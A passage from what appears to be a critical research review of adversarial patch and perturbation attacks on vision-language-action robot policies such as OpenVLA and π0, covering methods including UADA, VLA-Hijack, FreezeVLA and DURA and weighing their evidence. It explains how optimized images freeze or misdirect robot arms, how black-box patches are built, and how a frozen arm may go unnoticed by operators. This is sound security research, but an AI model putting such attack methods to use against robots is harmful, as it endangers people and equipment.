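Lu and colleagues made one patch using the OpenVLA version fine-tuned for the Long suite, and another using the general OpenVLA-7B model and real recordings from BridgeData V2. Their "physical" results, like those in the UADA paper, come from the LIBERO simulator. They tested two forms of OpenVLA-OFT, a single model trained on all four suites and a set of four models each trained on one suite. The table shows average success rates over 400 attempts. "Best earlier attack" means whichever of the UMA, UADA and targeted patches lowered success the most.

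| Policy under attack | No patch | Best earlier attack, LIBERO patch | UPA-RFAS, LIBERO patch | Best earlier attack, real-image patch | UPA-RFAS, real-image patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.0% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four models | 97.0% | 60.75% | 43.5% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

The transfer to OpenVLA-OFT is substantial. Lu's group tested no random patch on this policy, but in Xu's tests noise raised its failure rate by only 11.5 points, far less than the drops in the table. OpenVLA-OFT shares a base model with the surrogate, so the two models' features have a common origin. Lu's group specifies one fixed patch position per suite and doesn't say whether or how the patch appears in a wrist image.

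π0 shares no such origin, and the effect nearly vanishes. In the supplement to *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu's group describes the 86.0% as the strongest degradation among the attacks they compared. That is literally true, but the gap to the best earlier attack is 2.5 points, and the standard error of such a gap is about the same size. The six-point fall from 92.0% is probably real. It is also about what a random patch cost π0 in Xu's tests (4.8 points), and Lu's group reports no random patch for π0 either.

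Poor transfer only partly explains π0's high success rate under attack. When Wang, Xu and Li optimized UPA-RFAS for π0 itself, using Spatial images, π0 still succeeded in 76% of attempts on average. It succeeded in 97% on Object, slightly more than without a patch.

Lu's group removed the parts of UPA-RFAS one at a time. For the real-image patch on the four OpenVLA-OFT models, the robot's task success rate rose from 61.5% to 85.75% without the feature objective, and to 70.75% when only that objective's contrastive term was removed. Removing the attention objective, the semantic objective or the inner loop changed the average by one or two points, which is well within chance for 400 attempts. The test therefore detected little contribution from the parts that are new compared with EDPA.

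The semantic objective uses phrases for actions and for directions, and oddly, using only one of these sets produced a weaker attack than dropping the objective completely. Task success under attack was 71.25% with only the action phrases and 75.0% with only the direction phrases, compared with 63.5% without the objective. Either a badly chosen set of phrases weakens the patch, or patches from different optimization runs vary by ten points or more. If they vary that much, many of the paper's comparisons are less certain than they look, because they seem to rest on one patch per condition.

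The supplement also describes a test on a real robot, with three tasks repeated three times each. Every attempt with the patch failed, even when the group moved the patch. The group calls the test qualitative and names neither the robot nor the policy. With only nine attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 28%.

### Why the patches look like robot arms

Wang and colleagues, who developed UADA, noticed that some of their patches resemble the joints of a robot arm, although nothing in their objectives refers to an arm. They hypothesize that training on a narrow range of robots, filmed from a restricted set of camera positions, biases a VLA policy's internal representation towards the look of those robots, and that the optimizer finds shapes that exploit this bias. They base this on the appearance of the patches and did not test it experimentally.

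Xu and colleagues found arm-like structure in all the patches they examined, including those from EDPA. They attribute it to the visual encoder overfitting to the robot arm's appearance in third-person views. Robot datasets are small compared with internet data, and the arm appears in every third-person image, often filling much of it.

EDPA never uses the policy's actions, yet its patches still look like robot arms, which suggests that the resemblance comes from the visual features and not from the way the policy computes movements. Xu's group also points to how the policies rank in vulnerability. OpenVLA, which trained mainly on third-person images, is the most vulnerable. OpenVLA-OFT, which got wrist images only during fine-tuning, comes next. π0, which had wrist images from the start of its robot training, is the least vulnerable, and the patches made against it look least like arms.

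That order fits the overfitting explanation, but three policies can't establish it because they differ in many other ways. π0 has a different encoder and a different way of producing actions. π0 and the full OpenVLA-OFT also receive sensor readings of the arm's position, whereas OpenVLA has to find the arm in the image. We would expect this last difference to produce the same order even without overfitting.

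In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues offer a third explanation. They argue that a policy must locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement relative to an object, so a patch with arm-like features would give it a false starting point. If so, more varied training data might not remove the resemblance, because the policy would still need to find its arm.

Fu's group tested the idea by pasting an ordinary picture of a robot arm into the image as a control, in place of an optimized patch. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites, computed from their results. The two optimized patches come from real BridgeData V2 recordings.

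| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Picture of an arm | 50.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| UADA (x, y and z) | 35.9% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.8% | 73.5% | 17.8% |

On OpenVLA, the picture of an arm does clearly more harm than noise, and more than the UADA patch. UADA's 35.9% is far below the 100% that Wang's group reported for patches made from the same recordings, though the two groups may have optimized for different lengths of time. On UniVLA the picture adds only a few points, and on CronusVLA it is no worse than noise. The evidence that an arm-like shape misleads a policy is therefore good for OpenVLA but weak for the others.

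The VLA-Hijack patch has a much larger effect than the picture because it does two things at once. One part of its objective changes the visual features in the regions where the encoder's attention is strongest, which usually include the real arm. Another part moves the patch's own features towards those of an arm. When Fu's group removed the part that suppresses the real arm, transfer to UniVLA fell almost to the level without an attack, so a false arm seems to have little effect while the real one remains easy to find. Wang, Xu and Li also tested VLA-Hijack on π0, where success fell from 92% to 21% on average, so π0's resistance to EDPA and UPA-RFAS doesn't extend to every attack on visual features.

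Wang, Xu and Li then measured the resemblance. They collected the encoder's features for image tiles that show the robot and for tiles that show the background, and scored every tile by which group it fit better. Tiles under a UADA patch scored as strongly robot-like. The researchers also report a similar effect for UPA-RFAS.

This seems to conflict with the claim by Lu and colleagues that their patch transfers partly because it avoids imitating objects. The UPA-RFAS patch looks more abstract to people than the gripper-like UADA patch, but if the measurement is right, the encoder still represents it partly as a robot. How a patch looks to people would then be a poor guide to what it does, which would also weaken the original observation behind Wang's and Xu's explanations.

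Wang, Xu and Li tested most directly whether UADA depends on disturbing the robot's visual features, by adding a penalty for changing the features of the real robot's tiles. As they increased the penalty, the attack on OpenVLA's Spatial suite weakened until it did about as much harm as random noise. So disturbing the robot's features appears to be necessary for this attack. However, any strong penalty leaves the optimizer less freedom to cause errors, and they did not try an equally strong penalty on background tiles for comparison.

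None of these experiments shows whether the patches have arm-like features because of a flaw in the training data or because the policy needs to locate the arm. Testing this would require training two copies of the same policy, one on a few robots filmed from outside and the other on many robots and camera positions, and then optimizing new patches against each. If the patches for the second copy no longer had arm-like features, the explanations from Wang's and Xu's groups would be much better supported. If they still did, the account in *VLA-Hijack* would be the better one.

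## Images that make a policy stop acting

In September 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, described one of the first attacks that aim to make a VLA policy stop acting. They call it action freezing: the robot becomes persistently unresponsive and ignores whatever instruction comes next. (Theirs is a different group from the one that built UADA, although both first authors are called Wang.)

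FreezeVLA slightly changes every pixel of the camera image instead of adding a patch. In the main experiments, each color value changes by at most 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacker therefore has to alter the image after the camera has captured it. The attacker also computes a new change for each image, whereas a UADA patch works unchanged in every frame. Each altered image is meant to work across instructions, because the attacker has the policy's weights but doesn't know what the user will ask the robot to do.

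An attacker who can rewrite the whole camera stream could also cut it off, but a faint change leaves the image looking normal. Wang, Li and colleagues add that people may mistake a frozen arm for one that is on standby or has finished, which would delay a response. They did not test this with operators or monitoring software. A monitor that checks whether the task finishes on time would probably detect the freeze.

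### Which output means "stop"

The attack raises the probability of one output token that makes the robot do nothing. For SpatialVLA, an open policy from 2025 that outputs action chunks as discrete tokens, the attack targets the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a language model's output. If the policy outputs this token first, the chunk is empty and the arm has no action to carry out. Depending on its software, the robot could then hold the arm in place, repeat the last command or report an error.

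Wang, Li and colleagues refer to a special "do nothing" token for OpenVLA, but *OpenVLA* describes only 256 action tokens, one for each bin, and none is reserved for inaction. The closest match would be the token for the bin that contains zero, but this bin can differ between degrees of freedom because the bins for each one divide its own range of movements in the training data. If movements along x ran from −0.25 to 0.75, zero would be near bin 64. If movements along z ran from −0.5 to 0.5, it would be near bin 128. One token repeated seven times could therefore still move the arm along some axes. The group doesn't say which token it used or how many of the seven outputs had to match it, so it is unclear how still a "frozen" OpenVLA arm would be.

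The π0 result has a similar problem. The main text of *FreezeVLA* describes π0 as having an end-of-sequence token, but an appendix table lists its output as coming from continuous diffusion heads. These descriptions can't both apply to the attacked output, because the flow-matching π0 doesn't output action tokens and so has no token sequence to end. The attack fits the token-based variant, π0-FAST, instead.

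A copy of the π0 code on Hugging Face shows how such a policy could freeze. The decoder returns a chunk of zeros if the output lacks the text "Action: ", as it would if the first token were an end-of-sequence token. The attack on "π0" therefore probably targeted π0-FAST, and it can't show that the flow-matching version freezes.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "denial of action" from attacks that slow a system by increasing its computation, because an early end-of-sequence token gives the policy less to compute. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) added false spoken alerts such as "robot must stop immediately" to a simulated robot's audio transcript, and the language model controlling the robot often responded by stopping. They used neither the model's weights nor altered images.

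### Two nested searches

A policy's output depends on both the image and the instruction, so an image change that makes OpenVLA stop when the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate" may do nothing when it is "open the drawer". Wang, Li and colleagues therefore optimize each image against twenty instructions at once. Brown and colleagues had similarly averaged over many positions and rotations of their sticker so that it would work in conditions the attacker doesn't control.

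The inner of the two searches makes the instructions harder to freeze. It uses the gradient to find the word with the most influence on the stop token's probability, and swaps in a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. It keeps the synonym only if the stop token does not become more likely. The outer search then adjusts the image until the policy stops even under the reworded instructions, and the two searches alternate. Together they solve

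min over x′ of Σₚ max over p* in Syn(p) of −log Pr(stop | x′, p*)

where x is the clean image, x′ the altered one, which may differ from x by at most ε at any pixel, and Syn(p) the set of rewordings of instruction p. Suppose the stop token has a probability of 90% under "put the bowl on the scale" but only 20% under "put the bowl on the weighing machine". The first wording would contribute a loss of 0.1 and the second a loss of 1.6. The maximum selects the second, so the next change to the image works on the wording that resists best.

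WordNet's synonyms ignore context, so the reworded instructions soon stop making sense. In the group's example, "scale" becomes "weighing machine" and later "see cable car", and "wicker hoop" becomes "wickerwork bankroll". No user would say this to a robot, but the rewording only has to produce variety. Whether nonsense provides a useful kind of variety is an empirical question.

### How often the three policies froze

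The attack success rate in *FreezeVLA* is the share of altered images on which the policy freezes. *FreezeVLA* optimizes each image with twenty instructions and tests it with a different one, the task's original LIBERO instruction. In one version, the twenty instructions are chosen at random from other datasets. In the stronger version, OpenAI's o3 model writes them for the scene after looking at the image. The table shows averages over the four LIBERO suites, with every change limited to 4/255.

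| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0 (probably π0-FAST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimized against one instruction | 17.0% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Twenty random instructions | 92.0% | 49.0% | 25.4% |
| Twenty instructions from o3 | 93.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Twenty random instructions, reworded | 93.2% | 65.1% | 54.2% |
| Twenty instructions from o3, reworded | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |

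Most of the gain comes from using many instructions. On OpenVLA, twenty random instructions raise the rate from 17.0% to 92.0% without any rewording. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the number of instructions only on SpatialVLA, where the rate for random instructions with rewording rose from 20.0% with one to 65.1% with twenty. Most of that improvement came from the first ten.

The inner search in *FreezeVLA*, which rewords the instructions, matters much less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. The introduction gives margins of 78.4 points on OpenVLA, 53.2 on SpatialVLA and 57.3 on π0, but these are over the attack that uses a single instruction. Compared with using the same o3 instructions without rewording, the full method gains 2.0, 3.2 and 10.7 points. Rewording helps more when the instructions are random, adding 16.1 points on SpatialVLA and 28.8 on π0. It seems to substitute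 for instructions that suit the scene, but it works less well than they do on SpatialVLA, where unreworded o3 instructions beat reworded random ones by five points.

π0 is an exception to this pattern on the Spatial suite. Replacing random instructions with o3's barely changed the rate without rewording (18.8% and 18.4%) and lowered it from 46.5% to 41.1% with rewording. The group doesn't explain the drop. The tasks in this suite all involve picking up a black bowl and differ only in where the bowl stands, so a varied list of household actions may prepare the image poorly for them. The drop may also be chance, since nearly all the percentages fit a sample of 256 images per suite, which would give each suite's rate a standard error of up to three points.

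The claim that an image works "regardless of instruction" needs qualification. o3 wrote its instructions for the same scene, so some resemble the test instructions. For example, one is to open the top drawer, and a LIBERO task is to open the top drawer and put the bowl inside. With random instructions, which avoid most of this overlap, OpenVLA froze on 92.0% of images. The OpenVLA result therefore probably doesn't depend on the overlap, but the figures for SpatialVLA and π0 may overstate the attack's success. All the test instructions are short English commands from LIBERO, and the group did not try longer requests, other languages or rephrased commands.

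The size of the change matters at least as much. On SpatialVLA, again the only policy in this test, a limit of 1/255 caused almost no freezing. The rate was substantial at 4/255 and averaged over 95% at 8/255 and 16/255, whichever set of instructions the group had used. The 73.3% for SpatialVLA therefore reflects the chosen limit more than the policy's resistance to freezing. The gap between SpatialVLA and OpenVLA might nearly close at 8/255, a change of about 3% of the brightness range. Nobody knows whether the same holds for π0, which has the lowest rate of the three at 4/255.

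### Does a still arm keep the attack working?

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that freezing the arm is a more durable attack than misdirecting it, because a stopped arm leaves the camera's view unchanged and the attack persists. If the arm moves wrongly, the view changes, and a perturbation computed for one image soon no longer matches it.

A still arm helps an attack made for a single image, because the camera's view stays nearly the same and the attack can keep working. Universal patches don't need a still arm, since they have to work in every frame. With a UADA patch in its view, OpenVLA failed all its LIBERO tasks while the arm kept moving. The advantage of a still arm also depends on the camera. When the arm moves, only part of a third-person camera's image changes, but almost every pixel of a wrist camera's image does. OpenVLA uses only a third-person camera. The advantage should therefore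 be greatest for policies with a wrist camera, such as π0, but *FreezeVLA* treats the input as one image and doesn't mention a separate wrist view.

The group's evaluation can't settle the question because its success rate counts images, not attempts at a task. Wang, Li and colleagues altered images from the LIBERO datasets and checked what the policy output for them. They report no task failure rates, arm movements or real-robot trials, and they leave real-world testing to future work. Their 95.4% for OpenVLA is therefore not comparable with UADA's 100%, which is the share of attempts that failed. An arm that froze for one step and then continued would lose a twentieth of a second in LIBERO and would usually still finish the task.

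Whether a running robot stays frozen depends on how much successive images differ. In a simulator, a motionless scene normally produces the same image at each step. A policy that always picks the most probable token then gives the same output each time, so an arm that freezes once stays frozen, provided that output really means no movement.

The FreezeVLA optimization does not account for the noise of a real camera, changes in light or people walking past. In the extreme case, each new image would have an independent 95.4% chance of freezing OpenVLA, which would then output a normal action about once every 22 steps. For π0, at 59.8%, about two in every five outputs would be normal. Each normal action would move the arm, and the old alteration would no longer fit the camera image. The truth probably lies between this case and a permanent freeze, but the results on dataset images don't show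 where.

The argument also starts from an arm that has already stopped. To stop a moving arm, the attacker needs a change that fits the camera's current image. OpenVLA processes about six images a second on a consumer graphics card, according to *OpenVLA*, while the attack has to run the policy forwards and backwards many times for each of twenty instructions. The optimization would finish long after the arm had moved on. An attacker could get around this by preparing the change in advance for a predictable image, such as the first one from a robot that always starts in the same pose. Later attacks have avoided the problem by stopping arms with printed patches.

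A simulated test would need few resources. Researchers could start LIBERO attempts with the altered first image, add the same change and some realistic camera noise to every later image, and record how far the arm moves at each step. A second run that introduces the change halfway through the task would show whether the attack can stop an arm that is already moving.

### Policies that stall without an attack

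The best evidence that freezing can sustain itself comes from robots that were not under attack. While developing OpenVLA, its makers found that the original BridgeData V2 recordings contained many steps with an action of all zeros, including the first step of every demonstration. A policy trained on this data often predicted zeros and froze during tests. Removing the first step of each demonstration prevented this in most cases.

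*OpenVLA* reports the same problem in LIBERO, where policies that predict one step at a time learn to imitate the pauses in the demonstrations and freeze indefinitely at certain points in a task. To prevent this, the researchers removed every step in which the arm barely moved or turned and the gripper did not change.

A small share of pauses in the demonstrations can be enough to make a policy freeze. Suppose that, just before a grasp, 30% of the demonstrations contain a pause and the other 70% contain movements spread evenly over ten bins. Each of those bins has a probability of 7%, so the pause is the most probable output even though most demonstrations contain movement. A human demonstrator pauses briefly and then continues, but a policy that receives only the current image cannot tell that it has already paused. It outputs no movement, receives the same image and outputs no movement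 again.

This is the loop that Wang, Li and colleagues describe, and it happens with clean images. It supports their idea that a still arm can keep a policy from acting. It doesn't show that an adversarial image would do so equally well, because a pause learned from many demonstrations should persist despite small differences between images, while the effect of a 4/255 change may depend on exact pixel values.

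Natural pauses may also explain why random noise froze OpenVLA on 8.3% of images, and on 16.2% in the Spatial suite, but never froze SpatialVLA or π0. An end-of-sequence token is almost never a correct first output, whereas no movement is an ordinary action for OpenVLA. Some of the LIBERO images may come from moments when the demonstrator was holding still. If so, noise did not cause all of the 8.3%. The natural baseline for OpenVLA would be the freezing rate on unaltered images, which the paper does not report. Subtracting the random-noise rate instead puts the attack's effect on OpenVLA closer to 87 percentage points than to 95.

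OpenVLA also reports frequent freezing in RT-2-X, a proprietary policy with 55 billion parameters that could not be retrained. RT-2-X had been trained on BridgeData V2 with the all-zero actions left in. Its most likely action was often all zeros, so the evaluation used the second most likely action at every step, and RT-2-X performed much better. Using the second choice only when the first was all zeros worked worse, probably because querying the policy again took time and interrupted the movement.

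The same trick might weaken FreezeVLA, which only needs the stop token to be the most probable output. For example, software could forbid an end-of-sequence token at the start of a chunk and take the next most probable token instead. Wang, Li and colleagues did not test this defence. It would get the arm moving again, but the altered image may also have distorted the probabilities of the other tokens, in which case the arm would move wrongly instead of freezing. The rule would be harder to apply to OpenVLA, since a robot sometimes has good reason to hold still.

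## Patches that hold the arm still

FreezeVLA stops a policy by changing every pixel of an intercepted camera image. An attacker can try to get the same result with a patch in the scene by choosing "no movement" as the target action and optimizing one pattern to produce it in every frame. Wang and colleagues, who developed UADA, tried this on OpenVLA with a target of zero. In August 2026, another group reported a patch that stopped a real arm for as long as the patch was in the camera's view.

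### Zero as a target

In the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), Wang and colleagues pick one or more degrees of freedom and a value t that the policy should output for them. The patch minimizes a cross-entropy loss:

L_TMA = E[ −Σᵢ log Pr(bin containing t for degree of freedom i | x′) ]

Here x′ is the camera image with the patch in it. If the policy gives the target bin a probability of 1%, that degree of freedom adds 4.6 to the loss, and at 50% it adds 0.7. TMA doesn't need the correct action, whereas UADA uses it to find the far end of the range. TMA's loss also ignores how close a wrong bin is to the target, so if most of the probability is in the bin next to zero, the loss stays high even though the arm would hardly move.

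The main experiments set t to 0, which is an action value rather than a bin number. Bin 0 stands for the lowest value in the range, so targeting it would move the arm backwards at full speed. The paper's formula requires t to lie between the smallest and largest allowed actions. In their supplement, Wang and colleagues also test targets of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and a bin number can't be negative or a fraction.

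A movement value of zero may not hold the arm exactly still. On OpenVLA's scale, 0 is the middle of the range of movements in the training data. If movements along x ran from −0.6 to 0.8, the middle would be 0.1, and an arm with a target of zero would creep forward. Over 280 steps, it would move as far as it would in 28 steps at a speed of 1. Wang's group doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The gripper's state is either open or closed, so zero doesn't mean "no change" for it.

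The table shows average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites for patches that set different parts of the action to zero. Software pasted all the patches, including those made from the real recordings in BridgeData V2, into simulated images.

| Part of the action set to zero | Patch made from LIBERO images | Patch made from real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise patch | 28.3% | 28.3% |
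| Movement along x | 99.5% | 68.7% |
| Movement along y | 99.8% | 84.2% |
| Movement along z | 99.3% | 51.0% |
| Rotation about x | 67.6% | 58.6% |
| Rotation about y | 98.2% | 68.8% |
| Rotation about z | 93.2% | 51.2% |
| Gripper | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| Movement along x, y and z | 100% | 86.6% |

The all-translation patch made from LIBERO images caused every attempt to fail, as would be expected if the arm stayed in place and couldn't carry a bowl to a plate. But failure rates were nearly as high when the patch targeted only one axis and left the others free. The gripper patch made from real recordings, which didn't target the arm's movement at all, caused more failures than the patch for all three translations.

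Among the patches made from LIBERO images, those that set rotation about x (the fourth degree of freedom) to zero had the lowest failure rate. Wang and colleagues explain that many tasks don't need this rotation, so losing it does little harm. That fits the Object suite, where the failure rate was only 37.4%, but it fits the Spatial suite poorly, where the rate was 94.0%. Every Spatial task is to move a bowl, which the group gives as an example of an object that the arm can grasp without this rotation.

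The supplement describes all three rotations as unnecessary for one Spatial task, yet patches that set rotation about y or z to zero made every attempt on the Spatial suite fail. Zeroing only an unneeded rotation should not have affected success on that task, so these patches probably disturbed the rest of the action too, either through the visual features or because each of OpenVLA's tokens depends on the ones before it.

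A patch can cause a high failure rate without holding the arm still. Under the tight step limits in Wang's tests, a patch that only slowed the arm could make the robot fail the longest tasks.

The direct evidence on movement comes from plotted trajectories, where Wang and colleagues saw that the arm's range of motion along x clearly shrank when the patch targeted x, and that the arm moved less overall than under UADA or UPA. They don't report how far the arm travelled. None of their patches targeted all seven numbers at once, so even a patch that worked perfectly would have left the arm free to turn or move its fingers. TMA constrained the arm, but the results don't establish that the arm froze.

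### DURA, a patch that looks like an ordinary picture

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DURA, a diffusion-based unrestricted robotic attack. Like TMA, DURA optimizes one patch over many frames and instructions towards a fixed target action. Its loss covers translation, rotation and the gripper, with the most weight on translation. The target action can be to stay still or to move, such as by driving forward.

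DURA's main novelty is that it makes the patch with a diffusion model, which is trained to produce natural-looking pictures by removing noise step by step. DURA adds some noise to an ordinary picture and has the model remove it. After each step, the attack changes the picture slightly to bring the policy's output closer to the target action. The next denoising step smooths out some of whatever looks unnatural, and DURA also keeps pulling the picture towards the version the model would have produced without the attack.

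With white-box access, the attacker uses the policy's gradients to find the direction of each shift. With black-box access, the attacker sends the policy images and instructions and sees only the actions it returns. DURA tries many random variations of the picture and moves towards those that bring the actions closer to the target. This takes about 200,000 queries per patch at the default setting. An outsider could hardly send that many chosen images to a robot in somebody else's factory, but a person who owns the same robot or has access to the same policy might. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues had left black-box access to future work.

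The table gives DURA's failure rates on OpenVLA, which average 23.5% without a patch. The clean patch is an ordinary, unoptimized picture. TMA-NES is a black-box version of TMA that Han's group built for comparison.

| Failure rate on LIBERO (OpenVLA) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean patch | 27.0% | 38.0% | 26.0% | 67.0% | 39.5% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
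| DURA, black-box, from simulated images | 100% | 96.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| DURA, black-box, from real recordings | 97.0% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| TMA-NES, from simulated images | 43.0% | 36.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 42.3% |
| TMA-NES, from real recordings | 41.0% | 35.0% | 28.0% | 53.0% | 39.3% |

The white-box result is 100% for patches from either source. Han's group, like Wang's, calls the patches made from real recordings "physical", but it tested them in the LIBERO simulator too.

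The clean patch is a better baseline than no patch because Han's group tested it themselves. Their no-patch figures match those in Wang's paper to the decimal for every suite, so they probably copied them. Compared with the clean patch, the black-box patches raise the average failure rate by 46.5 points (simulated images) and 39.8 points (real recordings). On Long, the increases are only 13 and 7 points. If the whole-number percentages mean 100 attempts per suite, the 7-point gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

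Han and colleagues emphasize that black-box DURA beats TMA-NES by at least 40 points. But TMA-NES did about as much harm as a clean, unoptimized patch, so this margin mostly repeats DURA's comparison with the clean patch. They also list FreezeVLA at 95.4%, below DURA's 100%, but FreezeVLA's figure is a percentage of images, not attempts.

On π0-FAST, DURA caused every attempt to fail with either white-box or black-box access, compared with 20.8% for the clean patch and 58.0% for white-box TMA. Oddly, the black-box attack did better here than on OpenVLA. One possible reason is that the decoder returns a chunk of zeros when it can't read the output. If the target was no movement, a patch that garbled the output would have hit the target exactly. Han's group doesn't examine this possibility, which wouldn't apply to the flow-matching π0 because it has no output text to garble.

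Common image filters barely helped. Under the strongest JPEG compression, the failure rate was still 90% on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST, and the rate stayed at 98% or higher with fewer colour levels or added noise. Han's group also computed six image-quality scores on patched LIBERO scenes, and DURA's patches scored closer to the unpatched scene than those from UADA, UPA and TMA. The group did not ask people whether they would notice the patch, which matters if a printed picture is to lie on a workbench for hours.

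### Attack precision

Han and colleagues recognize that a failed task doesn't show that the arm did what the attacker wanted. They therefore also report attack precision (AP), the share of steps in which the action matches the target:

AP = (1/N) Σᵢ (matching steps in attempt i / all steps in attempt i)

If the target is no movement, and the action matches it in 150 of the 200 steps of one attempt and 25 of the 100 steps of another, the shares are 75% and 25%, and AP is their average, 50%. On OpenVLA, AP averaged 82.0% with white-box access and 67.3% with black-box access, over 100 attempts per suite, compared with 25.0% without a patch.

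This is much better evidence of control than a failure rate, but the 25.0% is puzzling. OpenVLA's developers removed the motionless steps from the LIBERO demonstrations, so the policy shouldn't normally stand still a quarter of the time. Failed attempts where the arm got stuck may account for some of it. More likely, the matching rule also counts slow movements or ignores part of the action. Han's group doesn't state how close an action has to be to count as a match, so we can't treat 82.0% as the share of time the arm stood still.

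Han and colleagues also lack a control for their claim that the optimized pattern, rather than the mere presence of a patch, causes the freezing. They base this on the 25.0% baseline, which was measured with no patch in view. Testing the claim would require the AP of the clean patch, but they report clean-patch results only for task failure.

Even at face value, the average AP leaves room for movement. In an attempt of 280 steps, an AP of 82% means the policy outputs something other than the target action in about 50 steps, or 2.5 simulated seconds. At 67.3%, it would do so in about 92 steps. AP also varies a lot between suites, from 61% to 99% with white-box access and from 48% to 84% with black-box access. On the suite with 61%, every attempt failed although almost two in five actions didn't match the target, so the arm must have moved in at least some of those failures.

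### The Franka trial

Han's group printed a patch and tested it on a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper and one fixed camera. Without the patch, the arm completed its task of putting a slice of bread into a basket. When the patch came into view partway through, the arm moved to the target action and stayed still. It resumed the task when the patch was removed and stopped again when the patch came back.

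Switching the patch on and off within one run is a good design because it helps separate the patch's effect from other causes of freezing. A broken motor would not recover when the patch was removed, and neither would a policy that had stalled by itself in front of an unchanged scene. The instruction, policy weights and robot stayed the same throughout.

Han and colleagues describe the freezing as repeatable, but they give no number of trials or success rate for the real arm. They show one sequence with one task, and they don't name the policy that controlled the arm or say whether the patch came from the white-box or the black-box attack. They also claim that a patch made the arm move forward by mistake, but they don't say how many times this happened.

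The trial also lacks a plain printed picture as a control. Any unfamiliar object in the scene might stall the arm, and removing it would then restart the arm. The clean patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by up to 26 points in one simulated suite, so the control is worth a few extra minutes of robot time. If the arm ignored an ordinary print of the same size but stopped for the optimized one several times in a row, that would be much stronger evidence that the optimized pattern causes the freeze.

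It is less surprising that the arm resumed, because a policy like OpenVLA has no memory of earlier images. An arm that has stood still leaves the bread, basket and gripper where they were, so the next clean image looks like an ordinary moment in the task. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same return to normal for diffusion policies, which also denoise their actions but needn't take a written instruction. The attacker switches between patches that each push the robot in one direction, and once no patch is in view, normal behaviour returns with the next action chunk. Some effects on other attacked policies outlast the patch, especially if the arm has moved in the meantime.

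### Standing still compared with maximal deviation

A target of zero is in one respect easier to optimize for than UADA's target, because it stays the same in every frame, while UADA's switches between the two ends of the range.

Zero is also close to what a policy often outputs without an attack. In Wang's simulated tests on movement along x, outputs under attack missed targets of −0.5 and 0.5 by an average of 0.05 to 0.07, about half as much as they missed the full-speed targets of −1 and 1. Average failure rates fell from 99.5% with a target of zero to 82.5% and 87.8% with the half-speed targets and below 80% with the full-speed targets. This pattern nearly disappeared for patches made from real recordings, where a target of zero caused 68.7% failures and the other four targets caused between 58.3% and 68.8%.

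A third advantage is that a policy that stops moving can stay stopped, as OpenVLA's stalls without any attack suggest. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* reports that OpenVLA stalled after fine-tuning on data from a motion planner, and that filtering out near-motionless actions, about a third of the data, greatly reduced the problem. The policy's own tendency to stay still would help a patch that brings it to a halt.

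Newer policies may not have this tendency. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave an empty instruction to six fine-tuned policies, including π0.5 and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, in LIBERO's Goal scenes. The arm moved in all 1,200 attempts. They note that the training data contain no examples of a policy being asked to hold still, and that some developers also delete motionless steps. Deleting those steps prevents unwanted stalls, but it may also make it harder for a patch to freeze the arm. Nobody has compared freezing patches on two copies of the same policy, one trained with motionless steps and one without.

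Holding the arm still is also a stricter goal than making it fail a task. The patch has to work at nearly every step and for every part of the action, whereas a patch that makes the arm deviate may need to work only until the arm has knocked the bowl over or left the camera's view. Small errors also add up, so an average drift of 0.17 millimetres per step moves the gripper five centimetres in 300 steps.

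Jang's group observed such drift in policies trained to stand still. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 to hold still when instructions were empty or meaningless, using three random seeds. On the inputs of this kind that they tested, the policies never completed a task and hardly ever touched anything, but in many attempts the arm drifted by five centimetres or more. Depending on the input, the arm stayed within five centimetres in 87.5 to 100% of attempts for one seed, but in only 1 to 57% for another. Direct training to hold still gave uneven results, so a patch that has to produce the same output without retraining the policy probably leaves some movement too.

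Jang and colleagues count an attempt as a non-start only if the arm stays within five centimetres of its starting point, touches nothing and completes no task. The same rule, applied from the moment a patch appears, would distinguish a frozen arm from a slow or misdirected one better than attack precision does, because it depends on the arm's movement rather than the policy's output. Neither Wang's nor Han's group reports this measurement for its patches.

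## Patches based on, or visible for, only part of a task

The attacks on OpenVLA and π0 described so far mostly use images from complete task runs to make the patch, and the LIBERO tests keep the patch in view from the first step to the last. Two studies from 2026 each drop one of these conditions. In June, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, gave the attacker only the opening frames of a run. In September, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, took the patch away partway through a task and counted how often the policy could still finish. (Xiaofei Wang and Mingliang Han, who led the June study, did not work on UADA, whose first two authors are also a Wang and a Han.)

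### An attacker who sees only the first frames

In the June study, the attacker sees the first K frames of a run, along with the arm's positions and the policy's actions in those frames. K is 10, 20, 30 or 40, which is half a second to two seconds of simulated time. The attacker then adds one patch, which stays in the same place in every later frame.

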